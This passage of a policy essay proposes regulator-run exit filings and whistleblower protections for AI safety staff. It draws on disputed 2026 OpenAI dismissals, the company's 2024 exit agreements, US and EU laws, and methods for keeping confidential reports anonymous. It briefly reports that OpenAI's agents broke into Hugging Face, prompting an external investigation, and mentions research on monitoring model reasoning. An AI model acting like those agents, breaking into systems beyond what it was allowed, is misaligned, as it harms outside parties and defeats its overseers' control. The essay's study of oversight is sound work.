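With a written form, everyone answers the same questions, and there is a dated record of what they said. But a form gives no chance to follow up on a vague answer, as a reporter did after Jacob Coxon's resignation post.

In an article by SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, retention specialist Beth Carvin recommends that exit interviews go beyond "Why did you leave?" She suggests having departing employees rate managers, working conditions and other parts of the job, then pooling the answers. Senior managers can dismiss one complaint as coming from a disgruntled employee, but it is harder to dismiss the same complaint from seven people. Her example is Ameridose, a drug manufacturer that shared many owners with the pharmacy at the centre of a deadly US meningitis outbreak in 2012. After the outbreak, a former Ameridose quality control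 technician said managers had overruled him when he tried to stop a production line over missing labels.

Carvin runs a company that sells exit-interview technology, so she has a commercial interest in the method. The Ameridose case also does not show that an exit interview would have prevented anything. The managers who overruled the technician already knew what worried him, and in an interview run by the company he might simply have told them again.

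For AI, the regulator should conduct the interviews. It could collect a written form from everyone who leaves, then interview those who were dismissed, reported a hazard or gave an account that differed from the company's. It should also interview some leavers chosen at random, so that an invitation does not reveal that someone complained.

### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, and the two sides have given conflicting accounts of why. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Mikita Balesni worked on the same problem and on tests for misaligned behaviour. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

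Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had also worked on a sensitive investigation. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, examine internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni took part in OpenAI's investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

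The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", breaking its policies and its trust (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an account online.

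Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was the way he had communicated with METR, although he wrote that "talking to METR was my job." He said he received no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing.

Balesni gave a similar account, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it had lost trust in him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any, called the dismissals pretextual and invited the company to put its specific concerns to the three in writing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that Balesni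 was coordinating work between companies on keeping models monitorable. They write that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang said OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's inbox. By her account, she had received access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. She said the executive's messages appeared mixed in with her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

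In the letter, the three also denied that any of them had leaked to The Information, which published an article in September about OpenAI's Astra model and possible designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the leak damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

OpenAI rejected their account of its motives. In a statement on 9 October, it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter"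 (The News International, *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims*, 2026).

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that all three employees had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the trio's recommendations, which included continuing to work with outside evaluators. The leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

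| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was contact with METR a reason? | Did not link the dismissals to it, and said the mishandling went further | Korbak says it was the only reason he heard | Any messages at issue |
| Did they break a policy? | Yes, all three, more than once | They believe they acted within their jobs and the norms of the time | The policies, their wording and the dates |
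| Did Wang misuse the inbox? | No specific public answer | She had permission and reported the accident | The IT requests and access records |
| Was safety work the real reason? | No | Balesni says it was | How OpenAI treated others who did the same things |

Both sides may be leaving things out. OpenAI has published no evidence for the further breach it describes, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was. The researchers chose which events to explain, and they may not know everything the investigation found. A person can also both break a confidentiality rule and raise a valid safety concern, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome.

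The trio feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). The trio had also worried about reduced access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The agreements do not show why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, and by early December no court, regulator or independent reviewer appears to have published a finding on that.

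### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the company fired her within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and warning about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

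The timing justifies an investigation but does not prove retaliation. An employer may receive a real complaint about someone who has recently objected to a product, and ignoring it would be unfair to the person who complained. A company could equally use a weak complaint as an excuse to retaliate. An investigator would want to know three things that are not public: when the male employee complained, whom the company interviewed, and whether the managers who decided the case were the ones whose launch she had opposed.

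This case is harder to resolve through a filing than the October dismissals because the conduct at issue has nothing to do with AI. A reviewer who understood model testing could judge whether her child-safety warnings were reasonable, but not whether she had discriminated against a colleague, so the regulator would need help from an employment investigator.

### What the company must answer

OpenAI explained three dismissals with one sentence about "sensitive information", although those dismissed describe quite different events. A company's response should address each person separately and, as on Form U5, name the policy and describe the conduct. The company should also have to quote the rule as it stood on the day of the alleged breach and tell the regulator if it wrote or changed the rule afterwards, because Korbak and his colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real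 time" during the Hugging Face investigation.

The company should also state when the conduct happened, when managers learned of it, when the investigation began and who made the final decision. If the company had known of a breach for six months and acted only after the person objected to a release, it would have to explain the delay. Its account would look stronger if it had opened the investigation before the objection.

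The response should list the safety concerns the person raised, whether or not the company thinks they were connected to the departure. Insurers look back 24 months, but someone in AI safety may raise dozens of minor points in that time. A list limited to written objections and reports to senior managers from the last 12 months would be easier to complete. In Beiermeister's case, that list would have included her objection to the launch if she had put it in writing. OpenAI could have listed it without conceding that it had anything to do with her dismissal.

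The company should then answer each concern in the departing person's statement that the regulator has passed on. It could accept the concern and say what it has done, dispute it and give evidence, or say it is still investigating and give a completion date. In its memo, OpenAI agreed with the trio's recommendations in general terms. Under this rule, OpenAI would have to say, for example, whether it accepted their claim that models were becoming harder to monitor, and what it would do about it.

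Finally, an officer should sign the response after making reasonable enquiries, including checking the relevant records. The officer should preferably be someone who did not decide on the dismissal. Having to sign gives one senior person a reason to ask awkward questions before the response goes out, when mistakes are still easy to fix.

If the company or the researcher sees the other's statement first, they can choose reasons that avoid the strongest evidence. Both should therefore send the regulator a sealed first account by the same date. The regulator would then give each side whatever it was allowed to share of the other's account, and each would have ten business days to reply. Either could add facts later, but the regulator would know what had changed. In October, each side's public explanation grew as the other spoke, and sealed accounts would have made it easier to tell whether they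 were adapting their accounts or only answering new questions.

### Legitimate reasons for silence

A company can have good reasons for keeping some details of a dismissal from the public. Describing a leaked document may repeat the leak. Explaining how the company detected unauthorised sharing might help the next person avoid detection, and details of a weakness in a model's monitoring could help an attacker. A colleague who complains of discrimination may have asked for privacy, and the person dismissed may not want future employers to read about the case. Company lawyers often advise saying little when a lawsuit is likely.

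Most of these reasons apply to public statements and are weaker when a regulator can keep the answer confidential. The company could give the regulator the full explanation and state in the main response what kind of information it was withholding, such as a colleague's personal details or a security weakness. Embarrassment should not be an accepted reason for withholding information.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and is another of OpenAI's four assessors, has agreed to something similar. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,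 Apollo may say so. An exit-filing rule should copy the provision on reporting refusals but not the confirmation requirement, which would let a company hold back a former employee's claim by refusing to confirm it.

### Testing the accounts

A dismissed employee usually loses access to the evidence on the same day. Korbak could hardly have gone back to collect his messages after a guard took his badge, and copying them beforehand might have broken a policy. The company should therefore have to preserve relevant records from when it opens an investigation into someone in a covered role, or from the trigger if that comes first. The departing person's form should have space to list messages, test results and meetings that the regulator should review.

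In the October cases, the IT department's records should show whether and when Wang asked to lose access to the inbox, and a message to the executive would show how quickly she reported opening the email. METR would have its own copies of the correspondence with Korbak. Balesni's documents could be compared before and after he removed the sensitive details. Records would leave some questions open, since a log can show that Wang opened an email but not that she did so by accident.

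The regulator should separately interview the departing person, the manager who made the decision and colleagues who saw the events, and keep the company's lawyers out of the colleagues' interviews. It should ask each of them for details that the others can confirm, such as who attended a meeting. It should also ask how the company treated other people who had broken the same rule. This comparison counted against Wells Fargo in the Aaron Olson arbitration.

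Penalties for false statements give both sides a reason to be careful. US law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, but a state regulator would need a rule of its own. For a company thinking only about money, lying is a bad bet when

q × F > G

where q is the chance that the regulator discovers the lie, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from lying. If a false reason would protect a product launch worth $20 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine has to exceed $200 million. If better records raise the chance to 50%, a fine above $40 million is enough. This makes record-keeping more valuable than it looks, since legislators are unlikely to approve enormous fines for paperwork. Individuals should face much smaller fines, and only for knowing falsehoods, because a researcher who honestly misreads a test result has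 not lied.

A rebuttable presumption of retaliation would deal with cases where there is little evidence. If a company dismissed someone soon after a safety report, the regulator would assume that the report was a reason for the dismissal unless the company showed otherwise. It could point to evidence that it began its investigation before the report, or that it had dismissed others for the same conduct. California already applies a similar presumption to some retaliation claims when the employer acts within 90 days. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. A presumption would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, which has the records of the complaint against her and could still show that the complaint was the true reason.

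The presumption could easily be too broad, because safety staff raise concerns as part of their job. If someone raises concerns at random times, on average once every six months, the chance that at least one falls in the 90 days before an unrelated dismissal is about 39%. At an average of one a month, the chance is about 95%, so the presumption would apply to nearly every dismissal of such a person, including one for theft. The presumption should therefore apply only to written reports of what Senator Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill calls a "substantial and specific" danger, or to formal objections to a particular release.

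Timing can also help prevent abuse. An employee who learns of a misconduct investigation might file a safety report the next day to gain protection. The regulator should still investigate the hazard, which may be real, but only reports made before the employee knew of the investigation should count towards the presumption. A company might respond by opening investigations early against anyone likely to object, so it should have to show what evidence it had when it opened each one.

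## Protecting statements from nondisclosure agreements and loss of equity

A departing researcher may already have signed a contract that seems to forbid a statement to the regulator, and may own shares that are hard to sell without the company's help. OpenAI used both contracts and shares to pressure people who left, and the public learned of it only in May 2024. Most current proposals for protecting AI employees respond to that case.

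### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, when he announced his resignation in April 2024. He did not mention then that he had refused to sign an exit agreement. He confirmed the refusal in an online comment on 11 May and said that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. Even after refusing, he was only partly free to speak, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

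Six days later the news site Vox published the terms. As quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, they banned criticism for life and made it a breach even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) uses documents obtained by Vox to show how OpenAI got departing staff to sign its exit agreements. It gave them seven days, although their original contracts allowed 60, and discouraged at least one of them from consulting a lawyer. It extended the deadline when people objected. When they objected to losing their shares, it threatened instead to exclude them from future tender offers, the sales a private company organises so that staff can sell their shares for cash. Someone who drafts such agreements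 for a living told Mowshowitz that asking for a non-disparagement promise in return for equity was mostly standard, but the seven-day deadline was not.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the Vox article. He said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that the papers gave that company sweeping powers over the shares. Altman's signature does not prove that he had read those passages, but the threat was clearly not just one lawyer's mistake. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024, yet its chief operating officer was still signing documents with similar language on 29 April.

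On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from their non-disparagement agreements, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. It did not release people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them (Quartz). AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but only five have said publicly that the company released them. The others may have had no reason to mention it.

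One or more anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC. In a letter of 1 July 2024, their lawyer asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from contacting regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports that the letter alleges at least four violations. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that August to ask how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had granted it. It is not publicly known whether the SEC took any action.

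Anthropic said that it, too, had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June 2024 and would not enforce the old ones. In a January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, Anthropic scored ten out of ten for stating that its agreements cannot block safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored seven. Meta and xAI scored zero because they had published no such assurance, so their contracts could be better than their scores suggest. All these changes were voluntary. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could still offer similarly restrictive terms.

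### Three ways to limit a gag

The weakest protection makes a contract term unenforceable once someone has spoken. If Kokotajlo had signed OpenAI's exit agreement and later reported a hazard to a regulator, OpenAI could still have sued him, although it would have lost. To rely on this protection, he would have needed to know that he would win and have enough money to pay a lawyer until the case ended.

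*Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's investigative arm, examined whether such terms still deter people. Most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that broad or unclear agreements discourage reporting even when a court would not enforce them, because employees may not know they are unenforceable. GAO spoke to only six outside organisations, chosen for their experience, and did not measure how many people stay silent. The effect is still plausible. If a leaver thinks there is a 5% chance that speaking will cost her $2 million in shares, her expected loss is $100,000 before legal fees, and she gains nothing financially by speaking.

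A law can instead ban the term itself. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using a non-disparagement term in an exit agreement to stop someone disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. An agreement with such a term must also state that the person remains free to disclose those acts. The Act may not protect someone who discloses that a developer released a dangerous model, since the release may break no law.

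The broadest protection bans any act that impedes a report. Under SEC Rule 21F-17, nobody may take any action to stop a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. The ban covers threats as well as contracts, and the SEC can act without showing that anyone stayed silent. It brought 11 cases over impeding whistleblowers in the 2024 fiscal year, the most in any year, and 32 between 2011 and November 2024. The largest penalty was $18 million. However, the SEC cannot give anyone their job back. Sayidali and colleagues also complain that companies keep writing unenforceable agreements because these still keep people quiet.

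A broad ban also covers terms that allow a report but undermine it. Officials at the Federal Trade Commission told GAO that some agreements require people to inform the company whenever law enforcement contacts them. The company can then prepare its answers before investigators arrive. An AI company with a similar term could learn who had reported a hazard even if the regulator kept the report secret. Settlements need the same scrutiny. OSHA will not close a retaliation case if the settlement restricts the employee's future reports to the government.

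### What AI employees can rely on now

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees in California whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
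| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or a danger from a "catastrophic risk" | Breaches of the EU AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger |
| Effect on contracts | Bars contracts that prevent a protected report | No agreement can waive the protection | No agreement can waive the protection |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to cover the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

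SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Gantt, a law student at Harvard, explains that the risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Gantt says a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes in its users would probably not qualify. Ryan Beiermeister's child-safety warning at OpenAI might not have been protected either. The danger might not have met the definition, and the law covers only employees responsible for critical safety incidents, which may exclude a vice-president of product policy. California's general whistleblower law covers far more employees, but only when they report a breach of the law.

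Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive also protects someone who breaks a confidentiality agreement, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive covers only breaches of law, but this limit matters less in Europe than in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A tester who reports that a company ignored such a risk may be reporting a breach. Each EU country applies the Directive through its own law, so a researcher in San Francisco could find the protection hard to use.

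Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the gap in American law by protecting reports of dangers that break no law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which tracks the bill, shows no action since the Senate sent it to committee in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

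The bill's most disputed wording protects someone who reports a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the quoted phrase. They argue that whistleblowers would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that "appropriately" has no settled meaning. If a tester reported that a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, and the company had added a weak filter the day before, the company could argue that it had responded and that the tester therefore had no protection.

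The phrase is meant to stop employees from reporting every alarming test result to the government while colleagues are still working on it. Safety teams routinely look for dangers, and a company that finds and fixes one has done what it should. But a regulator can set aside a report about a problem the company is already fixing, whereas an employee who misjudges what "appropriately" means may lose their job. An exit form can ask separately about the danger and the company's response, and protect the employee however they answer either question.

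### What remains exposed

Confidential reports to the government already have some protection from trade secret claims. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* quotes the provision and notes that, as in California, it does not cover reports of dangers that are lawful. The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract.

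Congress could extend the federal immunity to exit statements. States cannot amend that immunity, but they could prohibit developers from hiding serious unresolved hazards from the regulator. A departing employee who reported a hidden hazard would then be reporting a suspected violation of law, so the federal immunity would probably apply.

Unvested equity, the shares an employee has yet to earn, is harder to protect. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Grassley's bill offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation, but courts disagree about whether unvested shares count, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. Employees normally give up unvested shares when they resign anyway, so the danger for them is that the company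 ends their employment early, just before a large batch vests.

Former staff may also be unable to sell their vested shares, because a private company decides who may sell in a tender offer. If OpenAI and Anthropic go public, their former staff will eventually be able to sell on the open market, and the threat of exclusion from tender offers will become much weaker. Companies that stay private will still be able to make that threat.

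Employees on work visas also risk losing their right to stay in the United States, which often depends on an employer's sponsorship. Those who leave need a new sponsor quickly and may not want to upset a former employer while looking for one. Gitau and colleagues want withdrawal of sponsorship to count as retaliation. They would also let the person keep working for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending, though only Congress could grant that permission.

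Grassley's bill covers independent contractors, but some outside testers have no employment or paid contract with the developer. A researcher at an evaluation nonprofit, for example, may test a model under a partnership between the nonprofit and the developer. If she finds that the developer has misreported her results, it can't fire her, but it can cut off her access and damage the nonprofit's work. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. An exit rule that covers safety work by outsiders needs to be just as broad.

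### The case for secrecy

Companies have a serious argument against letting departing staff disclose anything they choose. As LawAI points out, if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a rival could get the model's weights and training methods by hiring a researcher. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research that competitors could soon copy. Publishing a dangerous result could also harm the public, for instance by showing a criminal or a foreign government how to get the same behaviour out of a similar model.

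These arguments support controlling where the information goes. LawAI suggests that a government reporting channel could partly address them, especially if the law protected no other route. For exit statements, the regulator could provide an encrypted form and tell people not to attach model files or working attack instructions. A departing staff member would write, for example, that the results of a March test for biological risks are in a particular folder and that two named managers have read them. The regulator would then demand the folder from the company, so the staff member would not have to copy anything. The regulator could also log every official who opened it.

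Gitau and colleagues would protect people who report through official channels, and also those who go public after those channels have failed or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would guard against a regulator that ignores reports, but a frightened employee may misjudge what is imminent, and nobody can take back published instructions for making a weapon. Technical details should go through the secure route first.

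Submitting statements securely to a regulator still carries some risk, because hackers can break into government systems and officials sometimes leave to work for a competitor. The regulator would need good security and criminal penalties for leaks before it could reasonably ask companies to trust it. Secure submission also doesn't help a company that mainly wants to avoid criticism, but the law has less reason to protect that interest.

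### A draft clause and a test

A clause for exit statements could read:

1. A developer must not impede an exit statement by contract, threat, payment, deadline or any other means.
2. A contract term is void so far as it limits an exit statement or requires the person to tell the developer about one.
3. A developer must not cancel, buy back, delay or block the sale of a person's equity, change their last day, withdraw visa sponsorship or cut off access for testing because they made an exit statement or might make one.
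4. A person who sends a statement through the regulator's secure channel is not liable for its contents under contract or trade secret law, unless they knew it was false.

Suppose a researcher resigns on 1 March 2027 with $2 million in vested shares. The company offers her $50,000 in severance if she promises within seven days not to share confidential information with "anyone". That offer already breaks paragraph 1, because "anyone" includes the regulator. The regulator can fine the company without waiting to see whether she stays silent. Even if she signs, paragraph 2 lets her make her statement.

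Suppose a departing safety employee doesn't sign a nondisclosure agreement and sends her exit statement on 15 March. On 20 June the company holds a tender offer that lets other former staff each sell a quarter of their shares, but excludes her. She keeps all her shares but loses the chance to sell $500,000 worth. If the price later falls by 40%, those shares are worth $300,000 and the exclusion has cost her $200,000. Back pay would not help, since the company owes her no wages. The right remedy is to make the company buy those shares at the June price.

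To get that remedy, she would have to prove why the company excluded her. A presumption of retaliation lasting 90 days would have run out on 13 June, a week before the sale. For equity, the presumption should therefore last two years after a statement. During that time, a company that treats the person's shares worse than those of other leavers should have to prove that it had another reason. It could show, for example, that it had excluded everyone who joined a competitor.

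The draft's four paragraphs also protect only statements to a regulator, whereas Kokotajlo, who inspired the draft, wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in public. The company could still threaten the researcher's $2 million if she told a newspaper that it released models too quickly. A fifth paragraph should forbid developers from making equity or severance depend on a promise not to criticise their safety practices. She could then give her opinion and discuss public facts, but not publish confidential test results. Some leavers would lose money, because a company that can't buy silence may offer less severance.

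## Choosing between public and confidential filing

The draft clause would protect a researcher who sends a statement to a regulator, but the drafter still has to decide who else can read the statement. If the researcher expects her old employer, her next employer and the press to see it, she will probably write more cautiously.

### Four routes

Suppose one of five people testing a developer's models for biological risks left because a manager had removed a failed test from a safety report.

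If the regulator published everything, as the SEC does with auditor changes, journalists, investors and the departing employee's former colleagues could read her account and the company's on the same day. The company would face questions even if the regulator never read the filing. But every future employer could see that she had accused a manager of dishonesty, and the manager could sue her for defamation. Details of the failed test might also help someone misuse the model.

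A confidential filing would let a departing safety employee name the manager involved and say where the company keeps the relevant test results. A defamation suit against her would be unlikely to succeed, especially if the law gave her statement absolute privilege. But outsiders might not know she had left, in which case they could not press the company or notice if the regulator did nothing. The regulator would also hold descriptions of unresolved weaknesses at every major developer, which hackers would want.

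Under a split filing, the public would learn that someone had left a covered role, and only the regulator would learn why. FINRA's BrokerCheck works partly this way, since it leaves out the employer's stated reason for a termination. The public notice could give the role, the date, the size of the team and the name of the successor, none of which implies wrongdoing. It should omit whether the person resigned or was dismissed, and whether they reported a hazard.

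The regulator could also keep every filing confidential and publish yearly statistics. California is about to try this with other reports. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Attorney General, under SB 53, to produce an anonymised, aggregated report on what AI employees have disclosed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, must do the same for critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model. CalMatters (2025) points out that readers of the incident report will not learn which models are involved.

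| | Full publication | Confidential filing | Split filing | Confidential filing, then statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Low | High | High | High, if the figures hide individuals |
| Public pressure | Strong | Almost none | Moderate | Weak and late |
| Privacy | Poor | Good | The exit is public, the reasons are not | Good only in large groups |
| Defamation risk | High | Low | Low | Low |
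| Security | Poor | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator |
| If the regulator does nothing | Others can act | Outsiders may never know | Outsiders can ask about the exit | Outsiders may see a total, a year later |

The split filing is the best starting point because it gives outsiders a reliable list of departures without making researchers argue their case in public. The regulator could also publish statistics if it can do so without identifying anyone.

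### Anonymity in a team of five

A confidential statement carries the writer's name, which the regulator keeps secret. An exit statement can hardly be anonymous to the regulator, which has to match it to a departure. Keeping its contents from the company is harder than keeping the name secret. If five people knew about a failed test and one has just left, inspectors who ask about that test the following week effectively identify her as the source. The four who stayed may also come under suspicion.

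Even an inspection with no questions about the test can give her away. If everyone who leaves has to return a form, the company knows that she filed one, and wants to know whether she reported a hazard. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that she did. The regulator inspects after 60% of exits with a hazard report and 2% of other exits. If inspectors arrive, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 77%

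If the regulator inspected after 60% of all exits, regardless of what was written on the forms, the chance would stay at 10%. But this would require 60 inspections for every 100 exits, compared with about eight under the first policy.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, study how a regulator can use reports to choose its inspections while hiding whether any particular report exists. They assume that the company knows the regulator's method and every other report. Their guarantee applies to any pattern of inspections the company might see:

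chance of the pattern with the report ≤ chance without it + δ

The regulator chooses δ, and a smaller value gives more protection. Richter and Kusner prove that watching the inspections can improve the company's chance of guessing correctly by at most δ/2, or 2.5 percentage points when δ is 0.05. At that setting, a regulator that inspected after 50% of ordinary exits could inspect after at most 55% of exits with a hazard report. If the company had put the chance that a departing employee filed a hazard report at 10%, seeing an inspection would raise that estimate only to about 11%.

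This protection makes the reports less useful for choosing whom to inspect. One simple method is to pick a company at random some of the time, regardless of the reports. With five companies and δ at 0.05, Richter and Kusner's result means that this method would miss the company with the most reports at least 75% of the time, compared with 80% if every pick were random. Richter and Kusner propose adding random noise to a running count of reports about each company, then inspecting the company with the highest noisy count. This did much better in their simulations, and the noise grows only slowly as inspections accumulate. But it works best when one company has many more reports than the rest. If one developer has three hazard reports and the next has two, the noise could easily hide the difference.

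The guarantee protects someone less if her exit is already known, because it limits what the company learns from inspections but can't remove suspicions the company already has. If she argued with her manager about the failed test the week before she left, the company may be 80% sure that she reported it, and random inspections won't make it less sure. The guarantee also covers only which company or team the regulator selects, not what inspectors request once they arrive. They should therefore request all the test results from that quarter, even though these take longer to read.

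Even with a small δ, an inspection can reveal that someone reported a hazard. If a regulator never inspected after ordinary exits but inspected after 5% of exits with a hazard report, it would meet the limit of 0.05, but every inspection would prove that someone had reported. The regulator therefore also needs to inspect regularly when nobody has reported a hazard. Repeated reports also weaken the protection. Someone who files three could give the company an advantage of up to 7.5 percentage points.

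These protections for confidential filers don't work in an emergency, because a regulator that learns of a dangerous release planned for next week can't rely on a random inspection. The regulator should ask on the form whether the filer accepts the risk of being identified if it has to act at once. If she says no, the regulator may still have to act, but it should warn her first.

### How statistics identify people

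Suppose five developers have 20 covered exits in 2027, and the regulator publishes these figures:

| Developer | Exits | Leavers who reported a serious hazard |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 4 |

The table contains no names, but anyone who knows who left developer D can tell that this person reported a hazard. It also shows that none of the five people who left C and E reported one. Leaving D's figure blank would not help if the total stayed, because readers could subtract the other four developers' three reports from the total of four.

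If the regulator pooled the companies and published only the total, readers would learn that 4 out of 20 leavers reported a hazard. An outsider with no other information would put the chance that any particular leaver had reported one at 20%. But outsiders could not tell which developers had the problems, so no developer would face much pressure from the figures. Developer D might still guess correctly whether its own former employee reported a hazard, since it knows what that employee complained about before leaving.

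Frequent updates can reveal who filed a report, even when the regulator publishes only pooled totals. If the total rises from three to four in a quarter when only one person left, readers know who made the new report. The regulator should publish once a year and avoid overlapping totals.

Pooling several years of exits would allow the regulator to publish separate figures for some companies. It could publish a company's figure once it covered at least ten exits, provided that some leavers had reported a hazard and others had not. Developer A, with nine exits a year, would have 27 after three years, while developer D, with one a year, would need ten years to reach the minimum.

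Delaying publication would not by itself conceal anyone's identity. If the regulator published the 2027 table in 2030, readers could still identify the person who left D. She would have had time to find another job and perhaps sell her shares, but her warning would be three years old and the model might be out of use. The company might also learn of her report only after the proposed two-year presumption of retaliation had expired, so the presumption should start again when the table is published.

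SB 53 requires the Attorney General to leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, according to Public.Law. If only one or two employees reported in the first year, the Attorney General might have to leave out nearly everything of interest.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined how people in other industries reported wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a group that works with whistleblowers, and typically spent between one and a half and three hours researching each. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The main findings for an exit filing are:

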